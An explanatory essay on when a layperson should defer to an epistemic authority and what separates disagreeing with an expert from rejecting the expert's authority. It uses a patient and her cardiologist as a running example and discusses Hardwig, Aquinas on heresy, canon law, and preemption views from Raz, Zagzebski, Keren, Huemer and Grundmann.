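# Disagreeing with someone who knows more and rejecting their authority: when deference is required

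## What it is to take someone's word on a subject

Most of what people know they learned from other people. Philosophers who work in social epistemology ask when it is rational to rely on others in this way. Almost everyone agrees that a layperson should take seriously people who know more than she does, such as doctors, scientists, mechanics and teachers. Philosophers disagree about what she should do when she has heard one of them out and still thinks the claim is false. Some hold that she must give up her view, and others that she may keep it. Another question is whether keeping it means denying the other person's authority or merely disagreeing with him.

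Suppose a fifty-year-old woman has had chest pain for two weeks. Her father died of a heart attack, and she is sure the pain comes from her heart. A cardiologist examines her, reviews her ECG and blood test, and tells her it does not.

Philosophers call what he tells her testimony, a word they use whenever one person tells another that something is so, even without a court or oath. A friend who mentions that the taco truck is open has testified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* lists history, science, politics and other people among the things we learn about this way.

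The patient is sure, but confidence comes in degrees, called credences, which are expressed as probabilities from 0 to 1. Suppose her credence that the pain comes from her heart is 0.9 and her cardiologist's is 0.05. If we spoke only of belief and disbelief, she could disagree with him by believing the opposite or by suspending judgement. With credences, any difference is strictly speaking a disagreement, as Jäger (2022) points out in *Epistemic Authority*. If she lowered her credence to 0.3, she would still disagree with him, though she would think he was probably right.

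Two cardiologists with similar training and the same test results are epistemic peers, which means they are about equally well placed to judge the question. The patient's cardiologist is an epistemic authority for her, meaning that he is in a substantially better position than she is to know about the subject. Jäger imagines two people who are right 80 and 78 per cent of the time, and remarks that we would not normally call the first an authority for the second. These percentages are their track records, the share of past questions of a given kind that each answered correctly. Jäger sets no fixed minimum for the gap, which can vary with the subject and the stakes. If the gap is very wide, the specialist may rely on so much background and technical vocabulary that the layperson can learn little from him.

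Authority is also limited to particular subjects and times. The patient is the better judge of where the pain is and when it comes on, and the cardiologist has to take *her* word for it. She knows because she feels the pain, not because of any training, much as a caller abroad knows that the sun is shining there. The cardiologist's knowledge of hearts also doesn't make him an authority on every related question. If he proposed a further test with some risk of injury, he could tell her how large the risk was, but whether the reassurance would be worth the risk depends partly on what she values. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, makes the same point about epidemiologists, who know how a virus spreads but have no special knowledge of how to weigh infection against loneliness or lost schooling.

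Someone can be worth believing on a subject without being an authority on it. A person has standing on a subject when they are a reliable source on it, so that their word is a reason to believe what they say. Suppose a neighbour who knows a little about plants warns you that a shrub is poison oak. You can learn this from him, or from a botanist with a doctorate who studies that plant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses these two cases to illustrate that the belief you get from the botanist seems epistemically better, although both beliefs amount to knowledge.

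Deference is adopting a belief because another person holds it. Suppose a cardiologist takes a patient through her ECG until she can see for herself why it points away from a heart problem. She then agrees with him because she followed the argument, so she is not deferring to him.

### Authority over belief and authority to command

In ordinary speech, an authority is often someone who gives orders. The same person often also has the kind of authority that comes from knowing more about a subject. Jäger's example is the head of a fire department, who has the power to command because she knows more than others about fires and about getting people out of burning houses. But a firefighter who thinks it a mistake to leave the roof can obey her order to leave and still think it a mistake. The philosopher Benjamin McMyler, whom Jäger cites, observes that one can obey a commander without trusting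 her to have commanded the right thing, but cannot believe an authority without trusting them for the truth.

The hospital can discharge the patient, and the cardiologist can decline to prescribe a heart drug, but neither can order her to believe that her heart is sound. The cardiologist has a claim on her belief only because he is likely to be right.

Whether superior knowledge ever confers a right to command is a separate and disputed question. *Authority and Expertise*, an article in political philosophy, does not deny that political expertise exists, but rejects the inference from expertise to political authority. Several writers on belief nevertheless take their model from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who drew close parallels between authority to command and authority on what to believe. The parallel bears on what deference requires, but it gives nobody the power to order others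 what to think.

### Authorities and experts

An authority on a question is someone in a better position than you to answer it, whereas an expert ranks high in a field. Croce's *On What It Takes to Be an Expert* gives the example of a grandmother with a vague grasp of zoology who teaches her grandson how fish breathe. She is an authority for him on that question, though she is not an expert on fish. Croce also describes a friend who passes on what she has just learned in a beginners' course in Portuguese. Both women know more than the person asking, but neither knows more than most people who have looked into the matter at all.

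Defining an expert is harder. On Alvin Goldman's definition, the best known, an expert has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a field than most people do, and a very substantial number of true ones in total. Croce tests this definition by imagining a ski instructor with a remarkable memory. To help his brother cheat in a physiology examination, the instructor memorizes the correct answers to 10,000 questions. He now has a great many true beliefs about physiology but no idea how they fit together. Croce concludes that an expert must understand the field better than most people do. This is persuasive, because the instructor could not help a patient whose case was not among the 10,000.

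Someone can also be an expert without being an authority for a given person. Our cardiologist is an expert, but to an equally good colleague he is a peer. Jäger considers a more demanding notion of authority, on which an authority must be able and willing to help the other person reach the truth. A brilliant researcher who cannot explain anything to beginners would then not be an authority for them. This report needs only the simpler notion, on which an authority is someone in a better position to know.

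### Being an authority and being taken for one

People can mistake a charlatan for an authority or fail to notice a real one, so Jäger distinguishes three senses of the word. A person is an authority *in fact* for you if they are in a substantially better position than you to know, whatever you think of them. They are a *believed* authority if you think they are in such a position, whether or not you are right. They are a *recognised* authority if you think so and you are right.

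Suppose the patient first consults a healer who diagnoses illness by examining the iris, and whom she trusts completely. He is an authority for her only in the second sense. Now suppose the man next to her in the waiting room is the best cardiologist in the country. He is in fact an authority for her, but she can't benefit from his knowledge because she doesn't know who he is. The cardiologist who examines her is a recognised authority, because she correctly believes that this doctor knows far more about hearts than she does.

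If believing someone to be an authority were enough to make him one, two people could each be the other's authority at the same time, which cannot happen if an authority must really be the better judge. Recognition also does not pass along a chain. A patient may recognise her family doctor as an authority, and the doctor may recognise a professor of cardiology, while the patient has never heard of the professor. Most of the hard questions about deference concern recognised authorities, since a patient who doubts that her cardiologist knows more than she does has an obvious reason not to follow him. The definition of a recognised authority requires the patient's belief about him to be true, but does not require her to have good grounds for it, so a patient who trusted any man in a white coat would recognise an authority if the man happened to be one.

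Jäger's distinctions concern what one person believes about another. A society also treats some people as knowledgeable by giving them titles, posts and invitations to speak on television. Worsnip therefore contrasts two conceptions of an expert. On the *status* conception, experts are the people the public treats as privileged authorities on a subject. On the *reliability* conception, they are the people whose public statements on the subject have a good record of being right.

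Either conception raises a problem for the advice to defer to experts. Status is easy to see, but people who have it may be misinformed, swayed by their politics or funding, or lying. Reliable people deserve to be believed, but a layperson will struggle to identify them, because she would need to know the right answers to check theirs. As a compromise, Worsnip suggests treating people with the status as experts unless there are strong positive reasons to think them unreliable. This is sensible, if cautious, advice for the patient, but it is less helpful to someone who distrusts the institutions that grant the status.

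The dispute over status continues. Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik hold that nobody has expert authority unless the public appraises them as an expert. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, replies that the public is not equipped to judge between experts who disagree. Public appraisal may well decide whom people listen to, but it is much less clear how it could make anyone better at judging the cause of a chest pain.

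### Why nearly everyone depends on others

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, explains why even a careful person cannot check everything for herself and must take some things on others' word. He lists things that he believes without possessing the evidence for them: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because of the carburettor, that his own irregular heartbeat is of a certain kind. He can imagine getting the evidence for any one of these, but not for all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short." He might never be able to get some evidence, such as the case for relativity, since he doubts that he has the mathematical ability.

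Hardwig argues that one person can have good reasons to believe a claim by having good reasons to believe that *another* person has good reasons to believe it. The patient has not run the tests and would need years of training to do so. She could not judge the results, and she might not follow an explanation of them. Hardwig still counts her belief as rational, provided she has good reason to think that the cardiologist has made the necessary inquiries. Otherwise, we would have to accept that people become less rational as their society learns more, because each of them can check a smaller part of what it knows.

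She can ask other doctors whether this cardiologist is any good. Hardwig considers nearly the same case. Asking adds a link to the chain, from her to the other doctors to the cardiologist, and she depends on experts as much as before.

Experts also have to take other people's word. Hardwig describes an experiment on short-lived subatomic particles at the Stanford Linear Accelerator, published under the names of 99 physicists. About 50 of them spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 of the kind it wanted. No single person could have done the work, and many of the 99 would not have known how a given number in their own article was produced. Bird and Hills (2024) similarly argue in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge* that the division of labour in science makes it inevitable, and common, for experts to assert things they know only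 at second hand. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence for it, or in such cases only the community knows it and no individual does.

Hardwig's use of "expert" fits neither of Worsnip's conceptions exactly. His expert is someone who has studied a subject long and systematically, and is therefore less likely to be wrong about it than a layperson. This looks like a useful middle way, because an outsider can often find out who has done the work without knowing who is right. But it works only where long inquiry leads towards the truth, as Hardwig allows. Studying horoscopes for decades, for example, doesn't make someone's predictions more reliable.

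Our dependence on others is hard to dispute, but Hardwig draws two further conclusions that are easier to resist. One is that the layperson has no *evidence* for what she believes, because the case for the claim is no stronger after she learns of the expert's reasons than it was before. Worsnip answers that this notion of evidence is needlessly narrow, because when a reliable person says something, that is evidence that it is true. Worsnip seems to be right. When a patient hears about her cardiologist's test results, she gains evidence about her condition, even though the results themselves are no stronger than before.

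The other conclusion is that a layperson cannot rationally refuse to defer to experts she acknowledges. Hardwig thinks the patient should not diagnose herself, even after reading up on chest pain. She may raise objections, but the cardiologist must judge whether they are any good, since only someone with his training can assess them accurately. Hardwig makes exceptions where she has reason to think the expert is biased, lying, protecting his colleagues or refusing to admit a mistake. The argument has to rest on the claim that she cannot judge her own objections, because having to rely on others for most of her beliefs does not settle whether she must defer on this one.

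### How far deference can go

The patient could respond to the cardiologist in several ways that people loosely call deferring. She might give his word some weight and lower her credence from 0.9 to 0.5, which is a large change but doesn't amount to adopting his view. Worsnip finds it hard to deny that a genuine expert's testimony deserves at least significant weight, and few would dispute this.

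Or she might lower her estimate all the way to 0.05 because that is what the cardiologist thinks, which is deference in the strict sense. She can still count her father's heart attack as a reason for worry, but one that the cardiologist's word outweighs. A patient who defers more thoroughly would set her own reasons aside and believe what the cardiologist says because he says it. Philosophers call this preemption, because the authority's belief replaces her reasons instead of being added to them.

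The last two patients have the same credence, and an onlooker might not be able to tell them apart. But they would react differently if an aunt rang to say that she too had heart trouble. The patient who weighs reasons would immediately become a little more worried, while the one who has set hers aside would tell the cardiologist and wait for his opinion. Ward (2016), in *Expert testimony, law and epistemic authority*, draws a related contrast between a weak and a strong conception of deference to experts. He argues that only the weak one suits courts and other settings where people can publicly justify their reliance on experts, and that English courts generally try to avoid the strong one.

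Believing the cardiologist is also different from following his advice. The patient might take the antacid he recommends while still sure that her heart is at fault, perhaps because the tablets are harmless and she is tired of arguing. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* points out more generally that we can rely on experts without believing them on their authority. Conversely, she might adopt his credence of 0.05 and, without doubting him, still ask for another test because a one-in-twenty chance of heart disease is more than she is willing to live with.

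## Denying a claim and denying that someone is in a position to know

Suppose the patient still believes that her heart is causing the pain. We can't tell from this what she thinks of the cardiologist, because she could hold that belief in at least four ways.

She may disagree with the cardiologist *unwittingly*, because she doesn't know his view, as when she hasn't opened the letter he sent her. Her disagreement is *isolated* if she has heard him out and thinks he is an excellent cardiologist who has made a mistake about her. She rejects this claim but would take his word on the next. If his conclusion strikes her as so absurd that she stops trusting him about hearts, her response is *demotion*, which means lowering your estimate of how reliable someone is on a subject. In a *bare refusal*, she grants that he is more likely than she is to be right about this pain but still refuses to believe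 him.

| Attitude | Does she know his view? | Does she think him reliable about hearts? | Does she think him likelier than she is to be right about this pain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwitting disagreement | No | Yes | She has not compared their views |
| Isolated disagreement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Demotion | Yes | Less than before, or not at all | No |
| Bare refusal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Knowing disagreement is holding a view while aware that someone you recognise as an authority on the question denies it. Isolated disagreement and bare refusal are both forms of knowing disagreement.

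### What follows from saying that he is wrong

Nobody can know something that is false. A medieval doctor may have been sure that bleeding cured fevers, but he did not know it, because it doesn't. So the patient would contradict herself if she said, "He knows that it isn't my heart, but it is." Her own view commits her to a short argument:

1. If the cardiologist knows that the pain does not come from her heart, then it does not come from her heart.
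2. It does come from her heart.
3. So he does not know that it doesn't.

The argument is valid, so whoever denies a claim must also deny that anyone is in a position to know it. It doesn't follow that the cardiologist is no authority on hearts, because the third line concerns one belief of his, whereas his reliability concerns all the cases he judges. Suppose he has told a hundred people with chest pain that their hearts were sound, and was right about 95 of them. The patient thinks she is one of the other five, which is compatible with accepting his record, since it already includes five mistakes. One more error might be a reason to lower her estimate of him a little, but how much depends on the evidence.

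If all hundred patients took themselves to be exceptions, 95 of them would be wrong. To disagree sensibly, she therefore needs a reason to place herself among the other five. Feeling sure isn't enough if the 95 feel just as sure. She would have a better reason if she remembered on the way home that the pain comes on when she climbs stairs, and that she never told him this.

The phrase "in a position to know" can hide the difference between the cardiologist being wrong and his being unreliable. If it means that he is in a position to know *that* her heart is not the cause, she must deny it, since nobody can be in a position to know a falsehood. If it means that he is in a position to know *whether* her heart is the cause, she can agree, because he has the training, the ECG and the blood test. Someone with good eyesight in front of a clock is in a position to know the time, but can still misread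 it.

The reverse inferences do not hold. Suppose the laboratory swapped her blood sample with a stranger's, and both were normal. The cardiologist would be right about her heart, but many philosophers would say that he did not know it, because he was right by luck. An unreliable speaker can also be right, as the healer who reads irises might be in telling her that her heart is sound. So if she stops treating the cardiologist as an authority, she loses a reason to think that her heart is sound without gaining any reason to think that it isn't. People who discover that an expert is incompetent often take this as support for whatever he denied, which is a mistake unless he is wrong more often than chance.

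### Granting that he is likelier to be right

Bare refusal is the strangest of the four attitudes. "He is likelier than I am to be right about this pain, but it is my heart" is not a contradiction, because both halves could be true if the less likely thing has happened. The patient's sister could also consistently report that the patient thinks him likelier to be right but believes the opposite of what he says. It sounds odd when the patient says it about herself. G. E. Moore noticed the same oddity in sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which could easily be true but which nobody can sensibly assert.

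She says that the pain comes from her heart and he says that it does not, so exactly one of them is right. Since she knows what he told her, her credence that he is right should equal her credence that the pain does not come from her heart. If she thinks he is more likely to be right, that credence must be above 0.5. But she says her credence that the pain comes from her heart is 0.9, which leaves only 0.1 for his view. Her two estimates are inconsistent because they give the same claim two different probabilities.

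People who say this kind of thing often mean something more sensible. She may mean that he is right about chest pain more often than she is, but doesn't know about the stairs, so her disagreement is limited to this case. She may mean that she wants another test in case he is wrong, which doesn't require her to believe that he is. Or she may mean that since her father's death she can't shake off a fearful belief, whatever anyone tells her, and she need not claim that the belief is reasonable. The philosopher Bryan Frances uses the term "renegade" for someone who keeps a belief despite the disagreement of people she knows are better placed to judge, and asks when she is to blame for keeping it.

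The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas describes the reverse of bare refusal in *The Summa Theologica* (English edition of 1947), where he asks whether demons have faith. He answers that clear signs that the Church's teaching comes from God compel them to believe it, although they hate having to. On this view, recognising that a speaker does not err is enough to make someone believe, even if they would much rather not.

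### Aquinas on error and heresy

Aquinas also gave what may be the oldest careful account of the difference between denying a claim and rejecting the one who teaches it. He considered a Christian who rejects one article of faith, such as the doctrine of the Trinity, but accepts all the others, and he asked whether this person still holds the others by faith.

Aquinas argues that someone who rejects even one article of faith does not hold the others by faith. In his view, whether a belief is a matter of faith depends on the ground on which a person holds it. The ground of Christian faith is God's own truthfulness, made known through scripture and the teaching of the Church. Someone who follows that teaching as an infallible rule will accept everything it contains. If he accepts only the parts he likes, he is following his own choice, and he holds even those parts "by his own will and judgment".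 Aquinas compares him to a person who believes a theorem without knowing the proof, and who therefore lacks the geometer's knowledge even though they believe the same thing.

Aquinas argues that a believer cannot have faith in some articles but not others, even though a student can know some theorems but not others. Each theorem has its own proof, so a student can learn one without the next. The articles of faith, he argues, all rest on a single ground, so a person who gives up that ground gives it up for all of them.

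Aquinas applies this doctrine only to people who are obstinate. A person who denies an article without obstinacy is "no longer in heresy but only in error." A believer who has never heard of an article, but is prepared to believe everything the Church teaches, still has faith. In *Of Heresy*, a later question of the same work, Aquinas quotes Augustine's advice not to accuse people of heresy, however false their opinion, if they seek the truth carefully and are ready to change their minds. Augustine and Jerome disagreed about when the observances of the Jewish law had ceased to apply, and neither was a heretic. Aquinas explains that learned Christians had differed either on points that did not matter to the faith or on points that the Church had not yet settled.

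Obstinacy mattered a great deal in judging heresy. *Of Heresy* prescribes two warnings. If the person still refuses to give way, the Church is to excommunicate him and hand him over to the secular court to be put to death. The warnings were a mercy, but they also tested for obstinacy, since a man whom the Church had corrected twice could not claim to be unaware of its teaching. Some sixty years later, William of Ockham took up the problem of proving obstinacy from outward evidence. In his *Dialogus*, a master teaches a student a long list of ways to convict someone of it. The twelfth is to show that he errs against the faith and refuses to submit to correction.

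Unlike a patient who no longer treats her doctor as an authority, Aquinas's heretic still means to believe Christ. "Whoever believes, assents to someone's words", Aquinas writes, and the person believed comes before the particular things he teaches. The heretic goes wrong because he replaces what Christ taught with his own ideas and will not let the Church correct him. He resembles a patient who trusts the cardiology textbooks completely but thinks her cardiologist has misread them.

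### From canon law to the theologian's difficulties

Catholic law still distinguishes denying a doctrine from rejecting the Church's government. Canon 751 of the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law* defines heresy as the "obstinate denial or obstinate doubt", after baptism, of a truth that Catholics must believe as revealed. It defines schism separately, as refusing to submit to the pope or to remain in communion with those who do.

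Theologians also distinguish material heresy, a false belief held without obstinacy, from formal heresy, the same belief held obstinately. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Heresy*, a person who remains willing to accept the Church's decision is still a Catholic at heart, and his false beliefs are passing errors. A schismatic, by contrast, can believe every doctrine and leave the Church out of anger or ambition. Heresy and schism have become harder to separate since the Church defined papal infallibility as a dogma in 1870, because a person who rejects the pope's authority now usually denies a doctrine about that authority as well.

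The Church does not claim infallibility for most of its teaching, and this teaching offers a closer parallel to the patient. The Vatican's doctrinal office, the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, addressed it in *Donum Veritatis* (1990), an instruction on theologians. Catholics owe the assent of faith to what the Church infallibly declares to be revealed. They owe "religious submission of will and intellect" to teaching that is not definitive, and canon 752 expressly distinguishes this submission from an assent of faith.

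The instruction says that a theologian who has studied such a teaching in good faith and still finds the arguments against it more persuasive should reconsider his own opinion, listen to his colleagues' objections and explain the problem to the Church authorities. He should not campaign in the mass media, and he must stay open to further study. The Congregation treats this as a personal difficulty and reserves the word "dissent" for public opposition to the Church's teaching authority. One common form of dissent is the claim that theologians are free to ignore any teaching that isn't infallible, which goes further than rejecting a single teaching.

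Sullivan (1991), in *The Theologian's Ecclesial Vocation and the 1990 CDF Instruction*, concludes that the submission the Church asks for is a willingness to be taught, which a theologian can keep even if he does not believe a particular teaching. This fits the Instruction well, since it tells a theologian who cannot assent to remain open, not to assent regardless. But Sullivan objects to another passage, which says that a theologian cannot justify disagreement solely by his opinion that the opposite view is more probable. He asks how a theologian could sincerely assent if that opinion is well founded.

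The answer depends on what evidence the theologian counts when he judges the opposite view more probable. If he counts only the arguments, he could still assent, provided he thought the Church's word outweighed them. If he counts everything, including the Church's word, Sullivan is right. By assenting, he would believe out of loyalty what he himself thinks is probably false, which is the same fault as bare refusal.

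The Congregation also admits that some of the Church's practical judgements have been deficient, but warns against inferring from particular cases that the Church is "habitually mistaken" in them. That inference would be hasty, just as it would be hasty to call a cardiologist bad because of five errors in a hundred. But the Congregation's confidence rests partly on a belief in divine assistance, whereas the same confidence in a cardiologist has to be based on their record.

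### What carries over to authorities who can be wrong

Aquinas's harshest conclusion depends on the source being infallible. If a source cannot err, a believer who rejects something it has taught must give up her objection, deny that the source is infallible, or deny that it taught this point infallibly. Canon 749 leaves some room for the last option, since a doctrine counts as infallibly defined only if this is "manifestly evident". By contrast, a patient can consistently reject one of a cardiologist's claims and still trust him on others, because nobody assumed that he was always right.

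Even in the religious case, Aquinas may have reached his conclusion too quickly. Someone who stops believing that the Church is infallible might still think it an extremely reliable witness, and accept the remaining articles of faith because it teaches them. Aquinas would call this a kind of opinion rather than faith. But she would not be picking and choosing, because she would be taking the Church's word for things she could not have worked out for herself.

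The patient accepts nearly everything her cardiologist tells her about hearts on the single ground that he knows about hearts. For him, medicine resembles geometry, with a separate proof for each claim, but she can't follow the proofs. In that respect she is closer to Aquinas's believer than to his geometer, and the proofs don't explain why she can reject one claim and keep the rest. She can do so because her ground is that he is *usually* right, which supports each of his claims without guaranteeing any of them. An essay in the Church Life Journal draws a similar line between faith, which allows no partial assent, and belief in a series of claims from a "natural authority".

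Aquinas's question about grounds does apply here. A patient might agree with her cardiologist that she should walk more, that her blood pressure is a little high and that she worries too much, and reject only what he says about the pain. Her disagreement looks isolated, but if she believed the other three things before she met him, she isn't taking his word for anything. To find out, we would have to see what she does when he tells her something she had no opinion about, such as that one of her tablets does not mix with grapefruit juice. If she stops drinking the juice because his word convinced her that the mixture is dangerous, he still has standing with her.

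Readiness to be corrected also applies to the patient, but it has to mean something different for her. For Aquinas, a ruling by the Church settles the matter, and a person who is ready to be corrected gives way once he knows of it. If the patient had to give way as soon as her cardiologist repeated himself, she could never keep disagreeing with him after the conversation ended. Her readiness must mean that she will tell him about the stairs, listen to his answer, take a further test if he offers one, and change her mind if the result goes against her.

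A patient who would do none of this is obstinate, but she hasn't necessarily denied that her cardiologist is in a position to know. Aquinas could treat obstinacy about one article of faith as a refusal to follow the Church in general, because following an infallible rule means following it everywhere. But a cardiologist is fallible, so a frightened patient may refuse to change her mind about her chest pain and still believe everything else he tells her.

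### What it takes to disagree knowingly

A patient knowingly disagrees with her cardiologist only if she is aware of his view and aware that he is better placed than she is to judge. She does not know his view if she has not opened the letter that states it. If she mistook him for a receptionist passing on a guess when he gave her the result, she would know what he thought without knowing that an authority thought it.

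She also has to see that his view bears on her question, which is easier to overlook. Suppose he tells her only that her troponin is normal. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, so a normal result counts against a recent heart attack. If she has never heard the word, she may nod, go home and continue to believe that she had a heart attack last week, unaware that an authority has given her strong evidence against it. The same thing happens if she thinks he knows only about hearts in general and that only she can judge what is causing her chest pain. She knows better than he does how the pain feels, but that doesn't make her the better judge of its cause.

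In each of these cases someone can help her by telling her the missing fact: what the cardiologist concluded, who he is, or what troponin has to do with her pain. If she knows all three and still believes her heart is the cause, more information of this kind will not remove the disagreement. She then has to decide whether her own reasons should count at all against the word of someone who knows more.

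## The view that an authority's belief replaces your own reasons

Preemptionists think that a layperson should let the belief of anyone she recognises as an authority replace her own reasons, at least on the questions the authority knows about. They took the idea from Raz, who developed it to explain when one person's orders bind another.

### Raz's three theses about commands

Suppose two neighbours disagree about where a fence should go and ask an arbitrator to decide. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz sets out three theses that explain why they should accept the decision.

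The *dependence thesis* is that an authority should base his directives on reasons that already apply to the people he directs. The arbitrator should look at the deeds and the old survey because the neighbours themselves ought to go by them. The *normal justification thesis* is that the usual way to show that he has authority over them is to show that they will follow those reasons better by accepting his decision as binding than by trying to follow the reasons directly. This is probably true of neighbours who have each read the deeds in their own favour. The *preemption thesis* is that his decision replaces the reasons they asked him to weigh. A neighbour who treated the decision as one more consideration alongside the deeds would count the deeds twice, and the quarrel would start again.

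### Zagzebski's version for belief

Linda Zagzebski applied this account to belief in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Jarczewski (2025), in *Making sense of epistemic authority*, calls her version the classical theory, though it has many critics.

Zagzebski begins with trust in oneself. As she explains in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (2017), a person can't check one of her faculties without relying on other faculties that she could also question. The person therefore has to trust her faculties and use them as well as she can to get the truth, which Zagzebski calls being conscientious. Other people have similar faculties, so she is committed to trusting these people to some extent too. Some of them do what she would do if she were better at getting the truth, and these people are her epistemic authorities.

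Zagzebski holds that the patient is justified in taking the cardiologist as an authority if she conscientiously judges either of two things. The first is that she is more likely to form a true belief and avoid a false one by believing what he believes than by trying to work it out herself. The second is that a belief she takes from him is more likely to survive her own careful reflection than one she reaches on her own. Zagzebski includes the second because she thinks surviving reflection is the only test anyone has of whether a belief is true.

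According to the preemption thesis, the authority's belief then "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p", in Zagzebski's words, rather than just adding to them. Here *p* is the claim in question. The patient need not forget that her father died of a heart attack. Zagzebski writes that preempted reasons do not disappear and that we do not ignore them, because they still support beliefs outside the authority's domain. Her father's death is still a reason to think that her mother will worry when she hears about the pain.

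Unlike authority to command, authority over belief cannot create reasons. A government can give people a reason to drive on the left by ordering everyone to do so, even if nobody had such a reason before. But if a cardiologist has no good grounds for thinking that a heart is sound, his word gives the patient only a misleading reason to think so, as Keren points out in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*.

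Keren concludes that Zagzebski's first condition is too weak. He imagines Al, who is very likely to get a question wrong on his own and only slightly less likely to if he copies Sue, a second-year student. Copying Sue is the best method Al has, but it doesn't justify him in believing her answer. Zagzebski sees the problem, but Keren says she doesn't explain what else is needed. He suggests that a person must be justified in thinking that the authority has good reasons for her belief. The patient easily meets this requirement, since she watched her cardiologist read the ECG.

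### The track-record argument

Raz's main argument for preemption concerns an investor deciding whether to sell some shares. All he knows about his financial adviser is that she makes the right decision more often than he does. Raz argues that the investor can match her record only by letting her judgement replace his own altogether, and Zagzebski thinks the same holds for belief.

Suppose the cardiologist is right about 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions about hearts and the patient is right about 70 per cent. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the patient is no more likely to be wrong about a question when the cardiologist is wrong. On average, 100 questions would then divide as follows.

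| | Patient right | Patient wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist right | 63 | 27 |
| Cardiologist wrong | 7 | 3 |

They disagree on 34 questions. If she always adopts his answer, she is right about 90 of the 100. Suppose instead that she keeps her own view in a quarter of the disagreements, chosen at random. She is still right about the 63 questions that both of them get right. She also gets three quarters of the 27 that only he gets right and a quarter of the 7 that only she gets right, for a total of 85. If she kept her own view in half of the disagreements, she would be right about 80, and if she never deferred, she would be right about 70.

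She could do better than 90 per cent if she held out only in disagreements where she was more likely than he was to be right. But somebody who knows only the two track records cannot tell which disagreements those are. Feeling sure would help her only if she felt sure more often in the 7 cases than in the 27.

Keren objects that an investor must either sell or keep his shares, whereas the patient can suspend judgement. If she did so whenever she and the cardiologist disagreed, she would have 63 true beliefs, 3 false ones and no opinion on the other 34 questions. If she always followed him, she would have 90 true beliefs and 10 false ones. Suspending judgement therefore leaves her with 27 fewer true beliefs and 7 fewer false ones, which is better if a false belief is about four times as bad as a true one is good. Zagzebski says that we want true beliefs and want to avoid false ones, but we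 cannot tell from this how to weigh the two.

Keren's objection shows that the track-record argument doesn't establish that the patient must always adopt the cardiologist's view. But it doesn't justify her in remaining sure that her heart is at fault, because whether she follows him or suspends judgement when they disagree, she never believes the opposite of what he says.

### Trusting someone means lowering your guard

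Keren nevertheless accepts preemption, and his own argument starts from what it means to trust someone. Parents who trust a babysitter see her trustworthiness as a reason not to put cameras all over the house. If they install the cameras just in case, they don't trust her. Keren thinks that checking what a speaker says against all your other evidence is a similar precaution, taken in case the speaker is wrong. If you trust the speaker for the truth, you see a reason not to check, and so you let his word replace your own assessment.

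Keren supports this by considering when we can reasonably criticise each other. Suppose a man says "Trust me", you believe him, and he then complains that you did not consider the rest of your evidence. He seems to be taking back his invitation to trust him. If he had only given you strong evidence, he could make the same complaint without inconsistency. Keren thinks that trustworthy people in general make it *reasonable* to set your own evidence aside, while an authority makes it *irresponsible* not to. You may take a neighbour's word that the chemist is open, but it would not be wrong to check the opening hours.

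Jäger has two replies. The first is that Keren shows at most that people who trust in this way set their own reasons aside, which leaves open whether such trust is rational. The second is that trust comes in degrees, so the patient can be less vigilant without giving up vigilance completely. The second reply seems right even about babysitters, since most parents who trust one still leave a phone number and ask how the evening went.

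### Huemer's case against judging for yourself

Michael Huemer defends deference without making any claim about what trust or authority means. In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, he considers an ordinary person who wants to know the truth about a public controversy that many experts have studied. She could adopt the view that most of the experts hold, which he calls credulity, suspend judgement at once, or assess the arguments herself and give no weight to who endorses them. Teachers usually recommend the third option, which they call critical thinking, but Huemer argues that it is never the best of the three in ordinary cases.

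When the experts agree, a layperson who thinks the question through and reaches their conclusion is no more accurate than if she had taken their word. If she reaches a different conclusion, she is probably mistaken, since they are well informed and have spent longer on the question. If she can't decide, she has probably missed a truth she could have learned from them. When the experts are divided, people with every advantage have failed to settle the question, so she has little reason to trust any answer she reaches and should suspend judgement. Huemer compares her to someone with two measuring devices, one right 80 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. Anyone who could use only one would choose the first, even if the second were her own eyes.

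Huemer also asks his fellow philosophers to imagine that a sincere student has thought hard about whether moral claims can be true and has concluded that they cannot. Few of them would adopt this view because the student holds it. Huemer asks why they tell the student to believe his own conclusion if they don't think his methods are reliable enough for them to believe it too.

A layperson could consult the experts and also assess the arguments, giving some weight to each. Huemer grants that an ideal reasoner would expect to gain from the extra information. Ordinary people, however, tend to give their own impressions too much weight. Since a layperson's impression deserves very little weight next to those of many experts, he thinks the possible gain is too small to justify that risk.

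Huemer allows two exceptions. Most personal decisions have no published expert consensus, so people have to think those through for themselves. A layperson may also do better alone if she has good reason to believe that the experts are biased and that she is less so. The mere possibility that they are biased is not enough, because she might be biased too.

Huemer's argument fits the patient well, and he uses a friend with stomach pains as an example of someone who should not diagnose himself. But the argument does not establish preemption in Zagzebski's sense, because Huemer thinks laypeople will probably misuse their own reasons, whereas Zagzebski thinks those reasons should no longer count at all.

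### Why the reasons would stop counting

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann try to explain why your own reasons should no longer count once you know what an authority believes. They distinguish two ways new information can defeat a reason for belief. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann describes a man who sees widgets that look red and believes that they are red. A colleague then tells him that they are under a red light. This gives him no reason to think that the widgets are some other colour, but their red look no longer supports his belief, and looking again would not help, however vivid the red. Philosophers call information like the colleague's an undercutting defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the belief is false, and stronger reasons on the other side can outweigh it.

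Constantin and Grundmann think that the patient's own evidence about her heart loses its force as the red look does when she learns what the cardiologist believes. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, reconstructs their argument, which runs as follows for her case:

1. The patient has reason to believe that the cardiologist has considered her evidence and can judge it better than she can.
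2. If she gives any weight of her own to her father's heart attack, her credence will differ from his 0.05.
3. She therefore has reason to think that her credence will be less accurate than his.
4. It is irrational to adopt a credence when she knows of another that she has reason to think is more accurate.
5. So she should not give her father's heart attack any weight of her own.

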